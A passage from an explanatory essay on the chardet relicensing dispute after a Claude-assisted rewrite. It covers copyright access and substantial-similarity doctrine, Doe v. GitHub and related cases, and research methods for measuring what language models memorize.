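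Blanchard says that a programmer working from the Unicode specification would arrive at the table independently. But according to his own log, Claude's subagents extracted the entries of a table for renaming encodings from `universaldetector.py` on 27 February, and these are probably the entries that Copydetect matched. If so, the overlap is the result of copying, though not necessarily infringement. A replacement has to rename encodings the same way to stay compatible, much as the date function needed its boundary at 69, so a court might well filter the table out.

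Blanchard also ran `git blame` with its most aggressive setting for finding copied lines. It attributed all 3,931 lines of version 7.0.0 to Blanchard and none to Pilgrim. Claude generated the code, so this again shows that the command tracks changes to files rather than authorship. The result is good evidence that no substantial block of Pilgrim's text survived word for word, but Claude could still have used his design.

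The published comparisons also leave out version 5.2.0, the one that matters most for memorization. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 before Blanchard released version 6.0.0, so any code the model had memorized would have come from 5.2.0 or earlier. Blanchard compared version 7.0.0 with 6.0.0, with 1.0 and, in a reply to Pilgrim that Willison describes, with 1.1. A direct comparison with 5.2.0 would be easy to run, though it might not change the result much because 6.0.0 kept much of the earlier detection code.

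### Pilgrim's objection to the process

In an objection that Willison quotes, Pilgrim wrote that the LGPL requires modified code to stay under the LGPL. He considered it irrelevant that Blanchard called version 7.0.0 a complete rewrite, because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original and had not used a clean room. He also wrote that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

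Blanchard conceded that there had been no strict separation. But he argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that the new code is not a derivative work, and that he could show that it wasn't one by measuring the code directly.

Under current law, Blanchard has the stronger argument. The exposure Pilgrim cites establishes access, but the courts in *Altai* assumed access and still found no infringement. The LGPL's rule about modified versions applies only if version 7.0.0 is a modified version, which is in dispute.

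The process still matters as evidence of where any similarities came from. Corbet gives the example of a model that translates chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A similarity checker would find little in common between the two versions, but most people would consider the translation derived from the original. Blanchard's account of the new architecture is a better answer to this objection than his similarity scores, because a translation would normally keep the old architecture.

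### Arguments about the output

Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, looked for protected material in the new code. On 27 March he wrote, in a comment that Willison reproduces, that he saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, though he said he was not giving legal advice. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression that survived from earlier versions, or offered another workable theory of how Blanchard had violated the licence. Somebody could still find such expression.

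In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. She says Blanchard's knowledge of the old library could not be erased, but suggests that an AI model can help by acting as a neutral party between the people who write the specification and those who write the code. Claude's detailed description of chardet makes it hard to call the model neutral. Even so, she considers the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen.

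Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, also focused on the finished code. According to Blanchard, Perens advised that legal risk was no reason to reject an AI-written program if someone had verified that it had low similarity to other works. Perens compared AI to "a blender that mixes something close to the sum of human knowledge", so that nobody can recognize the result as derived from any one source. The comparison fails when a model has memorized a particular program closely enough to follow it. His advice is safer because it depends on checking the finished code.

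Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer, put less weight on textual similarity. Blanchard reports that Jun told the FOSS Backstage conference in Berlin that the question to ask is whether the new program keeps the old one's copyrighted "functionality architecture". Under the European ruling in *SAS Institute*, copyright does not protect a program's functionality, so the question makes most sense if it is about how the code is organized. Jun accepted that changing the licence could be legal if the architecture was genuinely new, whatever tool the developer had used. Of these replies to Pilgrim, Jun's sets the strictest test, because a low JPlag score alone would not meet it.

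### The dispute over the name

Many critics objected less to the rewrite than to its release as the next version of chardet. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity, and that Blanchard kept the name because users had trusted it for years. Corbet thought a new library with a different name would have caused much less fuss.

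Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided much of the controversy. He kept the old one so users would get the faster version automatically, since many projects would never have switched to a new package. Meeker treats the name as a trademark question and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control it after so many years as maintainer. Keeping the name made the new version look like a modification of the old one, but it doesn't affect whether the new code contains Pilgrim's expression.

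### What has happened since

Blanchard soon changed the licence again. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) originally called version 7.0.0 an "MIT-licensed rewrite". A later edition of the *Changelog* (2026) records a switch to the 0BSD licence in version 7.3.0, on 24 March, and says the new licence also covers all earlier releases of version 7. Unlike the MIT licence, 0BSD does not require users to keep a copyright notice.

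Fontana had raised a separate problem on a Fedora Linux mailing list, in a discussion started by Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for Fedora. Fontana was not persuaded that version 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work, but he questioned the use of the MIT licence on code that AI had written almost entirely. If copyright does not protect such code, Blanchard may have no right to attach conditions to it. Fontana later noted that Blanchard had responded by moving to 0BSD. Meeker points out that this change does not answer Pilgrim's claim of infringement. If version 7.0.0 did contain Pilgrim's protected code, Blanchard could not release that code under 0BSD either.

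The new version is still in use under the old name. The project released version 7.7.0 in October 2026, and chardet's page on the Python Package Index, the main site for distributing Python software, describes the rewritten releases as "not derivative" of the original code. chardet's *Changelog* marks most of the later changes as work done with Claude. One of them adopts a convention from Mozilla's detector for naming Hebrew encodings. Following a convention is not copying code, but Blanchard's log and similarity figures cover only the initial rewrite, not the months of development that followed.

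The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends copyleft licences, is conducting its own analysis. Bradley Kuhn, who leads this work, said it would take a long time and the Conservancy would publish the results. In the meantime, he advised anyone using chardet commercially to call their lawyer. ShiftMag mentions people on GitHub who offered to fund lawsuits, but none of the accounts cited here report that anyone has filed one.

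## Does training on code count as access to it?

Training on a program's source code would probably count as access to it, but American courts haven't settled whether to attribute that access to the model, its developer or the person using it. Access lets a copyright owner argue that copying explains a resemblance, but it doesn't make a resemblance infringing if it is trivial or involves only unprotected elements.

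### How a copyright owner proves access

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit divided infringement into two parts, copying and unlawful appropriation. The copyright owner can prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works share features that suggest copying. Unlawful appropriation requires substantial similarity in protected expression.

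A feature can therefore help to prove copying even if copyright does not protect it. The list name `bits` in the date function from the first section is too minor to be protected, but finding it in a rewrite could be evidence that the rewrite's author had worked from the old code. To win, the old code's owner would still have to find enough protected expression in the new version.

A copyright owner usually proves access by tracing how the work reached the defendant, or by showing that it circulated widely enough that the defendant probably came across it. Without evidence of access, the similarities have to be striking enough to rule out other explanations. Justia's *U.S. 9th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes *Biani v. Showtime*, a failed claim of this kind in which the similarities were not extensive enough to rule out coincidence or independent creation.

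The internet has made it harder to say what counts as a reasonable opportunity to see a work. The *Skidmore* judges remarked that an owner might establish access by a "trivial showing" that a work is available on demand. In its *Gray v. Perry Motion to File Amicus Brief and Amicus Brief* (2023), the Motion Picture Association asked the court to make clear that this remark had not changed the usual standard. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit has since tightened what an owner must allege about access in the age of social-media algorithms. It did so in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), where a photographer could not establish access merely by pointing out that he had posted his pictures on Instagram.

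The reason for this caution is that a person sees only a tiny part of what is online. That reason applies less well to a language model, whose developer may have collected most of the public code on the web and trained the model on all of it. If a file was in the training data, the model processed it rather than merely having an opportunity to see it.

### Copying from memory

A person can infringe copyright without knowing it. The leading example is *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), a decision by a federal trial court in New York. The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, said that George Harrison had taken its melody for "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat one short musical phrase and then another, over the same harmonies.

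The judge thought Harrison had tried out combinations of notes until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in "He's So Fine." He did not believe Harrison had copied on purpose, but held him liable because Harrison had access to the earlier song and had written essentially the same music.

Part of the evidence was a grace note, a brief ornamental note, that appeared at the same point in both melodies. A second composer would be unlikely to add such an odd detail by chance, and the law scholar Cronin compares it to copying a mistake. A useless comment or an unnecessary step can likewise be evidence of copying in a dispute over code. In Atari's dispute with Nintendo, the evidence included parts of Nintendo's program that Atari had reproduced but did not need.

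*Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000) took the idea further. The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964, and Michael Bolton released a song of the same name in 1991. The earlier song had never been a big hit, and nobody could show that Bolton remembered it. But he was a fan of the group and had grown up listening to this kind of music, and disc jockeys testified that stations had played the song. The Ninth Circuit considered this a weaker case than Harrison's but let the jury's verdict against Bolton stand.

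These cases make it difficult to defend an AI rewrite by saying that nobody meant to copy. A court would only have to accept that the original influenced the new work through something that stored it, as a model's weights can. It would not have to decide whether a model has anything like a subconscious. The evidence might even be better than it was against Bolton, because researchers can prompt a model and examine its output, while nobody could test what Bolton remembered.

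Both songwriters, however, had heard the earlier song themselves. The person who directs a coding agent may never have seen the original program, so the cases do not settle what happens when only the tool has memorized it.

### More access does not mean less similarity

Until 2020, the Ninth Circuit sometimes applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which a copyright owner with strong evidence of access could win with weaker evidence of similarity. The court ended the rule in *Skidmore*, where the owner of "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit, had sued Led Zeppelin over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". The jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule* (2020).

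The appeals court upheld the verdict and dropped the rule, writing that it "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts and the parties" (quoted in Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Denial of Certiorari Leaves in Place Ninth*). Nixon Peabody's *Inverse ratio ruling in Zeppelin copyright case* (2020) adds that the judges thought the rule unfairly favored the owners of the most accessible works. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected it, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch*.

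The change matters a good deal for code because a popular open-source library may appear in training data many times, copied into thousands of projects. Under the old rule, the library's owner could have argued that such extensive access made up for weak similarity. Now the owner has to prove substantial similarity however often the code appears in the training data.

In a later case, a defendant won despite having openly used the original. The tattoo artist Kat Von D based a tattoo on Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) reports that a jury found the tattoo not substantially similar to the photograph, and that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the judgment in January 2026. Some of the judges criticized the court's test, which has an objective part that compares specific elements of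 the two works and a subjective part that asks how an ordinary observer would respond to the whole. The subjective part is especially ill-suited to source code, because most people can't read it.

### Whose access is it?

At least three parties might have access to the original in an AI rewrite. The developer collected the code, the model processed it during training, and the user asked for the new program. A model cannot be sued, so its access matters only if a court attributes that access to the developer or the user.

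Attributing access to the developer is fairly easy, since the developer chose the training data and had copies of the files. The user's position is less clear. Suppose someone who has never heard of chardet asks an agent for a library that detects encodings, and the agent writes one that closely follows chardet's code. The user could truthfully say that they had never seen the original. But the user did not write the code either, and to succeed, a defence of independent creation should cover whatever produced the expression.

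Altai was liable for the ADAPTER code in OSCAR 3.4, the first version of its program, even though Claude Arney was the only person at the company who knew the code was there. A publisher that prints a plagiarized novel can likewise be liable, even if its editors acted honestly. Innocence does not excuse the copying, though courts can take it into account when they set damages.

A court could distinguish these examples because a coding model is neither an employee nor a novelist. But it would have to explain why a user should be free to publish copied code just because it came through a model. If the user's ignorance were enough, anyone could remove a licence by asking a model to reproduce a program they had avoided reading. Blanchard couldn't have used this argument anyway, because he knew the old code.

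Developers have tried to shift responsibility for outputs to users. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs, which they say the company copied in training and in Claude's output. Anthropic argues that users are responsible for any lyrics in the output because they supply the "volitional conduct", the deliberate act that causes a copy (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). The judge had not decided the point when PayAuthors published its report in October.

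If Anthropic wins this argument, someone who uses Claude for a rewrite would be worse off, because the user would be the one who made any infringing copy. The user could respond that Anthropic's model supplied the expression and that the prompt asked only for a program that does a certain job. Other courts may let claims against the developer proceed. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) describes a New York ruling that let a publisher pursue claims that OpenAI's outputs infringed its copyrights. The court decided only whether the claims were plausible, and the publisher still had to prove them.

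### When the training data are secret

A library's owner may suspect that a model was trained on it but will often have no list of training files to check. In a lawsuit, the owner can ask the court to order the model's developer to produce the relevant records. This is simpler if the developer is the defendant. If the owner sues only the model's user, the developer is outside the case.

The owner may not need direct evidence that the model trained on the code. Access requires only a reasonable opportunity to view or copy the work, and a court could infer from how developers usually collect data that a model trained on a well-known public library. In the case against GitHub discussed below, the complaint quotes a description of the training data for the coding assistant Copilot as including "all available public GitHub repositories". That description would cover any project that was public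 on GitHub at the time, although the model's developer could rebut the inference by showing that it had filtered the project out.

A model's answers can also be evidence that it was trained on the code. Claude's description of chardet, for instance, showed that it knew the design, though not necessarily from the code. If a model reproduced long passages of the code, that would be harder to explain another way.

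The secrecy of training data is a greater problem for a user who wants to prove there was no access. The user can show an empty folder and a clean session log, but can't show that the original code was absent from training data that only the developer has seen.

Whether the training was lawful is a separate question from whether it counts as access. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) cites *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), which held that copying books to train Claude was fair use. The Third Circuit appeals court has ruled against a defunct legal research startup that trained its system on material from the legal database Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Even if all training on public code is fair use, the model has still been exposed to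 the code. Accolade's engineers also read Sega's code lawfully, and a court could still have asked what they took from it.

### What *Doe v. GitHub* decided

The most prominent American case about AI coding tools has left these questions open. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over two such tools, Copilot and Codex. The programmers had published their code on GitHub under open-source licences. Many such licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms, which are called copyright management information (CMI). The programmers alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the CMI.

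They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids removing or altering CMI without permission. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed this claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) explains that he read section 1202(b) as covering only identical copies, which the programmers had not plausibly alleged. He then allowed an early appeal on whether copies must be identical, because other trial courts disagreed.

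The programmers lost again in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 16 September 2026. The court accepted that they faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But Judge Eric Miller wrote that, by the programmers' own account, the tools do not remove copyright management information (CMI) from a copy of an existing work but "create new works that never contained that information".

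Covering the author's name while photocopying a page removes copyright management information (CMI) from a copy. Writing a similar page from memory without adding the name does not, although that page might still infringe copyright. The court treated Copilot's output like the page written from memory.

CCIA, a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, quotes the rule in its article *Doe v. Github* (2026). The programmers had to allege that copyright management information (CMI) was actually removed or altered, not just that a "similar or derivative work" lacked it. CCIA acknowledges that the decision is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code, and that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

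Before the ruling, Bersh (2026) proposed a somewhat different rule in a law review note. He wanted courts to limit section 1202 claims against language models to outputs that exactly match the training data, partly so that courts would decide the larger copyright questions about AI directly. The Ninth Circuit's rule instead depends on whether someone removed CMI, and the degree of similarity may be evidence of that.

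The programmers' second theory was that the companies removed CMI from the code while preparing it for training. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given the court enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Another plaintiff could therefore still raise the theory.

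Two claims for breach of contract also survive. The appeal concerned only section 1202(b), so the trial court can still consider whether the companies broke promises about the use of the programmers' code.

### Why the ruling does not clear AI rewrites

The court used the phrase "new works" for code that, according to the complaint, was nearly identical to the programmers' own. The rule it adopted also allows a new work to be a derivative work. The court was not saying that Copilot's output is original or independent, although a developer might want to quote the phrase that way to defend an AI rewrite.

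The court also had no reason to decide whether the output infringed, so it did not have to discuss access, filter out unprotected elements or compare any programs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* points out that the programmers, unlike the plaintiffs in other AI cases, did not allege copyright infringement. The EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, made the same point.

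The ruling does remove one possible claim against someone in Blanchard's position. If a model writes new code that never carried Pilgrim's copyright notice, leaving the notice out probably doesn't violate section 1202(b) in the Ninth Circuit. Pilgrim could still argue that the new code contains his expression and that the LGPL therefore applies to it.

Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, draws a broader argument in AI developers' favor from *Oracle v. Rimini Street*. It says the decision defeats the claim that a model's outputs are derivative works simply because the model trained on someone's material. The reading is sound, but it helps a rewrite only if the output contains none of the original's protected expression.

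### Are the weights themselves a copy?

If a model has memorized a program, its weights might count as a copy of the program even before anyone prompts the model. US law defines a copy as a material object from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate a work, directly or with the help of a machine, so a compressed file is a copy even though nobody can read it without software.

In a pre-publication report on AI training released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office considered whether copying a model's weights also copies the works it was trained on. The Office saw a strong argument that it does when the weights retain a substantial amount of a work's protected expression, so the answer depends on the model and the work. The Office also rejected the comparison between training and human learning, partly because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read. Its views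 can influence courts but do not bind them.

Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court considered nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. It held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the lyrics in the output. OpenAI could appeal.

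In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty argued before the High Court in London that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. The judge agreed that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model's weights were not one because they neither store nor reproduce the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

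The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics on request. Getty relied on how Stable Diffusion had been made and did not contend that the model's weights contained its photographs. A court could accept both decisions by holding that a model's weights are a copy only of the training data it has memorized closely enough.

A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice related questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a press publisher's case about Google's chatbot. It asked whether training a language model involves reproduction when the model learns by observing patterns. It also asked whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's prompt leads the chatbot to display a publisher's text. An answer to the second question would bear directly on who is liable for copied code.

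By the Munich court's reasoning, putting a model that has memorized an old program on a clean-room implementation team would be like giving the team a copy of the program. This would apply only to programs the model had memorized, and we can't infer whether Claude memorized chardet from the fact that OpenAI's model memorized nine songs.

### Should memorization and infringement be kept apart?

Haviv and colleagues think courts and computer scientists have confused memorization with infringement. They argue that memorization is relevant to copying but neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model might memorize a passage that copyright does not protect, such as a standard interface. It might also produce something too close to a novel's plot and characters without repeating any of its sentences. They recommend judging the risk from a model's outputs, after filtering out unprotected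 elements as the court did in *Altai*.

They also emphasize that the strength of copyright protection varies. A work that consists mainly of facts or functional elements gets "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying, while one with many expressive choices gets "thick" protection, which also covers looser imitation. Much ordinary code would probably fall toward the thin end, so extracting a few common lines would mean little.

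This part of the argument fits existing law well. Their second claim, that successful extraction does not show that the weights contain a copy, is more disputed. It is an objection to A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann's definition of memorization in *The Files are in the Computer*. Under that definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorized a work in this sense may legally be a copy of it.

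Haviv and colleagues offer several objections:

- A PDF counts as a copy because standard software reliably reproduces the document. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains the same information, but arguably isn't a copy.
- Extraction is often unreliable and needs help from the person doing it. To get passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model, for example, researchers prompted it with other passages from the book.
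- Researchers have partly reconstructed images from scans of people's brains, but nobody concludes that the brain holds a copy of the image.

The comparison between a memorized text and an encrypted file works only if nobody has the key. The opening lines or even the title may be enough to retrieve the text, and anyone can supply those. A prompt of ten words cannot contain the next thousand words of a program, so if the model produces them exactly, most of the information must have come from its weights. If the standard is reliable retrieval, lyrics that ChatGPT produces in response to a simple request come close to meeting it.

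The objection is stronger when extraction takes a long prompt, many attempts and a researcher who already has the text and can recognize a successful result, because the researcher then supplies much of the information or effort. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition depends on whether reconstruction is possible, and courts may also want to know how difficult it is.

Oren Bracha, whom Haviv and colleagues cite, argues that a physical encoding falls outside what copyright is meant to protect. On his view, even clear evidence of memorization would not make a model's weights infringing.

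Memorizing the original code can disqualify a model from doing a clean-room rewrite, whatever a court decides about the model's weights. Compaq kept anyone who had read IBM's manual off its implementation team, even though merely remembering the manual was not infringement.

### How software projects treat people who have seen the original

Some open-source projects set a stricter standard for people than copyright law does. Wine, which lets Windows programs run on Linux and other systems, has long told anyone who has seen Microsoft's Windows source code not to contribute, regardless of how much they remember. The rule covers stolen code, code seen under a confidentiality agreement and disassembled code, with some exceptions for add-on components.

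Doubts about developers' exposure to Windows code disrupted ReactOS, a free operating system designed to run Windows software. In January 2006, one of its developers alleged that another had copied a function from disassembled Windows code. The accused developer said he had studied the Windows version but written his own, and that the two matched because there was only one way to write the function. The project audited its code and required developers to sign an agreement to follow its rules on reverse engineering. Under those rules, one person studied a Windows component and a different person wrote its replacement.

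Some confidentiality agreements include a "residuals clause", which lets employees use ideas and know-how that they retain in unaided memory after seeing another company's information. These clauses typically exclude material memorized on purpose and grant no licence to copyrights or patents, so an employee may reuse a technique they remember but not reproduce a page of code from memory.

Residuals clauses rely on people usually forgetting exact wording sooner than general ideas. A model may retain both, and its user may not be able to tell which influenced a particular function. The clauses are therefore a poor guide to AI rewrites, even though they distinguish ideas from code as copyright law does.

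Wine's rule would be simple to extend to models, and it would exclude most of them from most rewrites of popular open-source code. Whether projects should adopt such a rule is a separate policy question. A rule based on exposure makes practical sense for people because nobody can inspect what they remember, but outsiders can at least test how much of a particular program a model reproduces.

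## How can anyone measure what a model has memorized?

Researchers measure memorization by comparing a model's output with a text that may have been in its training data, or by checking the probabilities the model assigns to that text. Some tests show that a model can reproduce a passage, while others show only that the passage was probably in its training data. Memorized code is harder to detect because a model can remember what a program does and write it differently, which a test that compares only the text will usually miss.

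### Giving the model the first half

The most common test is prefix-and-suffix extraction, in which the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the rest. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses a passage of 100 tokens. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, such as a short word or part of a longer one. The tester supplies the first 50 tokens and counts the passage as extracted only if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

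The test is weak evidence of memorization if the second half is easy to guess. In the date function from the first section, for example, reproducing the comment would be much better evidence than reproducing the step that splits the text at the hyphens.

Testers usually have the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a memorized passage. In its example, an open model called Pythia produced the first 36 tokens of the passage's second half correctly. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the model chose a different one and never returned to the original text. If it had chosen the correct token there, every later token would have been correct too.

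Most chatbots and agents sample, which means they pick at random among the likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. When Pythia sampled, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens. A user would have needed about six attempts on average to get the passage, which the standard test had recorded as not extractable.

### Allowing for repeated attempts

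Hayes and colleagues therefore propose measuring how likely extraction is. Let *p* be the chance that one sample reproduces the target exactly. One sample fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

To find how many samples give a chance *q* of success, the tester solves for *n*:

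```
n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)
```

If *p* is 1% and the tester wants a 99% chance of success, the formula gives log(0.01) / log(0.99), or about 458.2, so the tester needs 459 samples. A single sample would miss the passage 99% of the time.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *p* without generating all those samples. They run the target text through the model once, note the probability of each correct token given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities together. For a 50-token passage, *p* is about 1% if each token has a probability of about 91%, and less than one in a quadrillion if each has a probability of 50%. Hayes and colleagues compared this shortcut with 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for a newer kind of model that does not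 have to write from left to right.

An agent doing a rewrite won't usually write each function 459 times, but a library may contain hundreds of functions. If the agent has a 1% chance of reproducing each of 500 functions, it will reproduce five on average. The chance is probably lower when the agent starts in an empty folder, because *p* is the probability of reproducing a passage when its exact first half is in the context window.

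### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to test whether a model was trained on a particular text. It gives more direct evidence of access than of memorization, since a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts from their training data than on similar texts outside it.

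The hard part is finding similar texts that the model has certainly not seen. One well-known benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training ended, but later researchers found that clues such as dates were enough to tell the two groups apart. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *HUBBLE* by training their own models. They inserted texts into the training data and randomly chose how many times each would appear, from zero to 256.

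The table gives results for their largest model trained on their largest dataset, using loss alone. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and a score of 1 means the test separates seen from unseen texts perfectly.

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
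| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best of three more elaborate methods did somewhat better at four copies. At 16 copies, it did somewhat better on the book passages but not on the biographies. No method could reliably detect a text that the model had seen once. Membership inference may therefore work for a widely copied library and fail for an obscure one. Loss-based tests also require the model's probabilities, which Ahmed and colleagues could not get for the four commercial models they studied.

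### Comparing the model with one that never saw the text

When a model reproduces a passage, it may have memorized it, or the passage may be easy to predict. Counterfactual memorization separates these explanations by comparing two models trained on the same data, except that one model's data omits the passage. If only the model trained on the passage can reproduce it, memorization is the likely cause. NEC used the same reasoning when it had an outside engineer write microcode without seeing Intel's, for comparison with Intel's and its own.

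Training a second large model for every passage would cost too much, so researchers approximate the comparison. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses saved copies of models from before and after a later stage of training. It calls the earlier copy the reference model and the later one the target model.

In one of their examples, both models had to complete a function that builds a request to Baidu's translation service. Each request includes a random number. The original function and the target model's version both picked one between 32,768 and 65,536. The reference model also wrote a plausible function, but it picked a number between 1 and 1,000,000. This suggests that the target model learned the unusual range from the training data, because the reference model wrote a plausible request to the same service without reproducing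 that range.

### Remembering the logic but not the text

The Baidu function would also have turned up in an ordinary text comparison, because the target model copied much of the wording. Meeus and colleagues, who work at Meta and Imperial College London, were more interested in cases where the wording differs. They call this functional memorization. A function meets their definition if:

- the target model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs;
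- the text of the two versions is not close, meaning a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of tokens they share;
- the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

The researchers tested four open models on functions of 10 to 50 lines from the models' training data. Another language model first picked out functions with meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules, and rejected textbook algorithms and tutorial code. Only 7–10% of the functions passed. For most of the datasets, the researchers then chose 5,000 of these at random.

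Each model received a function's opening line, which gives its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the docstring, a comment that describes what the function does. A coding agent then wrote ten test inputs, ran the original and both models' versions on them, and compared everything the functions did, including the values they returned, the errors they raised and the files they wrote. The inputs had to run at least 80% of the original's lines. The agent obtained a usable result for about 90% of the functions. The best simpler procedure the researchers tried, on one set of Python functions, did so for 12.8%.

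The models had functionally memorized between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and the dataset. The highest rates came from OLMo-3-32B, the largest model, on C and Rust code. The smaller OLMo-3-7B had consistently lower rates. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B reproduced that logic in completely reorganized code, which matched the original on 80% of the inputs but had a BLEU score of only 0.26. The reference model's version matched on none of them.

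Text comparison and behavior testing mostly flagged different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavior tests flagged. Of the functions flagged for similar text, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments.

The result matters for clean rooms because an agent could draw on a remembered program and still produce code that looks new. However, copyright does not protect what a function does, and a specification is supposed to describe that behavior. Functional memorization is therefore better evidence that the model was exposed to the original than that its code infringes. The behavior tests also can't show whether a model has kept the original's internal organization, which copyright may protect.

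Testers should run these tests before they give the model the specification. Running them on a finished rewrite wouldn't help, because any accurate rewrite should behave like the original. If a model has seen only a function's name and inputs but still produces the old program's arbitrary values, it has information about that program that wasn't in the prompt.

The percentages could be too high because, between the two saved copies, the target model trained on much more than the functions in the study. It may have become a better programmer, so some apparent memorization could be general skill. The percentages could also be too low, because the researchers let each model answer only once, always choosing the most probable token, and Hayes and colleagues showed that this misses memorized passages. The rates apply only to the selected functions, so they do not mean that a model has memorized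 up to 3.4% of all the code it trained on.

Running the tests took two to five minutes per function. A faster method is to show both versions to a language model and ask whether they do the same thing. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of non-matching functions, the best model found 68% of the real matches, compared with 26–29% for text comparisons.

### What makes a model memorize something

Wei and colleagues randomized how often each text appeared, so they could separate the effect of repetition from how easy the text was to predict. Memorization increased substantially with the number of copies, and the larger of their two model sizes needed fewer copies to memorize a text.

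They also trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, inserting the same texts the same number of times. The models trained on more data generally memorized less of those texts, which suggests that a text's share of the training data matters more than the number of copies alone.

Memorization also depends on when in training a model sees a text. The final model had not memorized the texts if they appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Meeus and colleagues studied code from a late stage of training, so their rates may be higher than those for code that a model saw only early on.

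A model is likely to memorize a popular open-source library because other projects often include copies of it and people publish modified versions. Model developers usually remove duplicates from their training data, but they may miss copies that have been edited or translated into another programming language. These variants may contribute to memorization. Meeus and colleagues found that Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behavior but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates with similar logic but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Part of this difference may be due to ordinary learning, since a model that has seen 83 ways of doing something should be able to write another.

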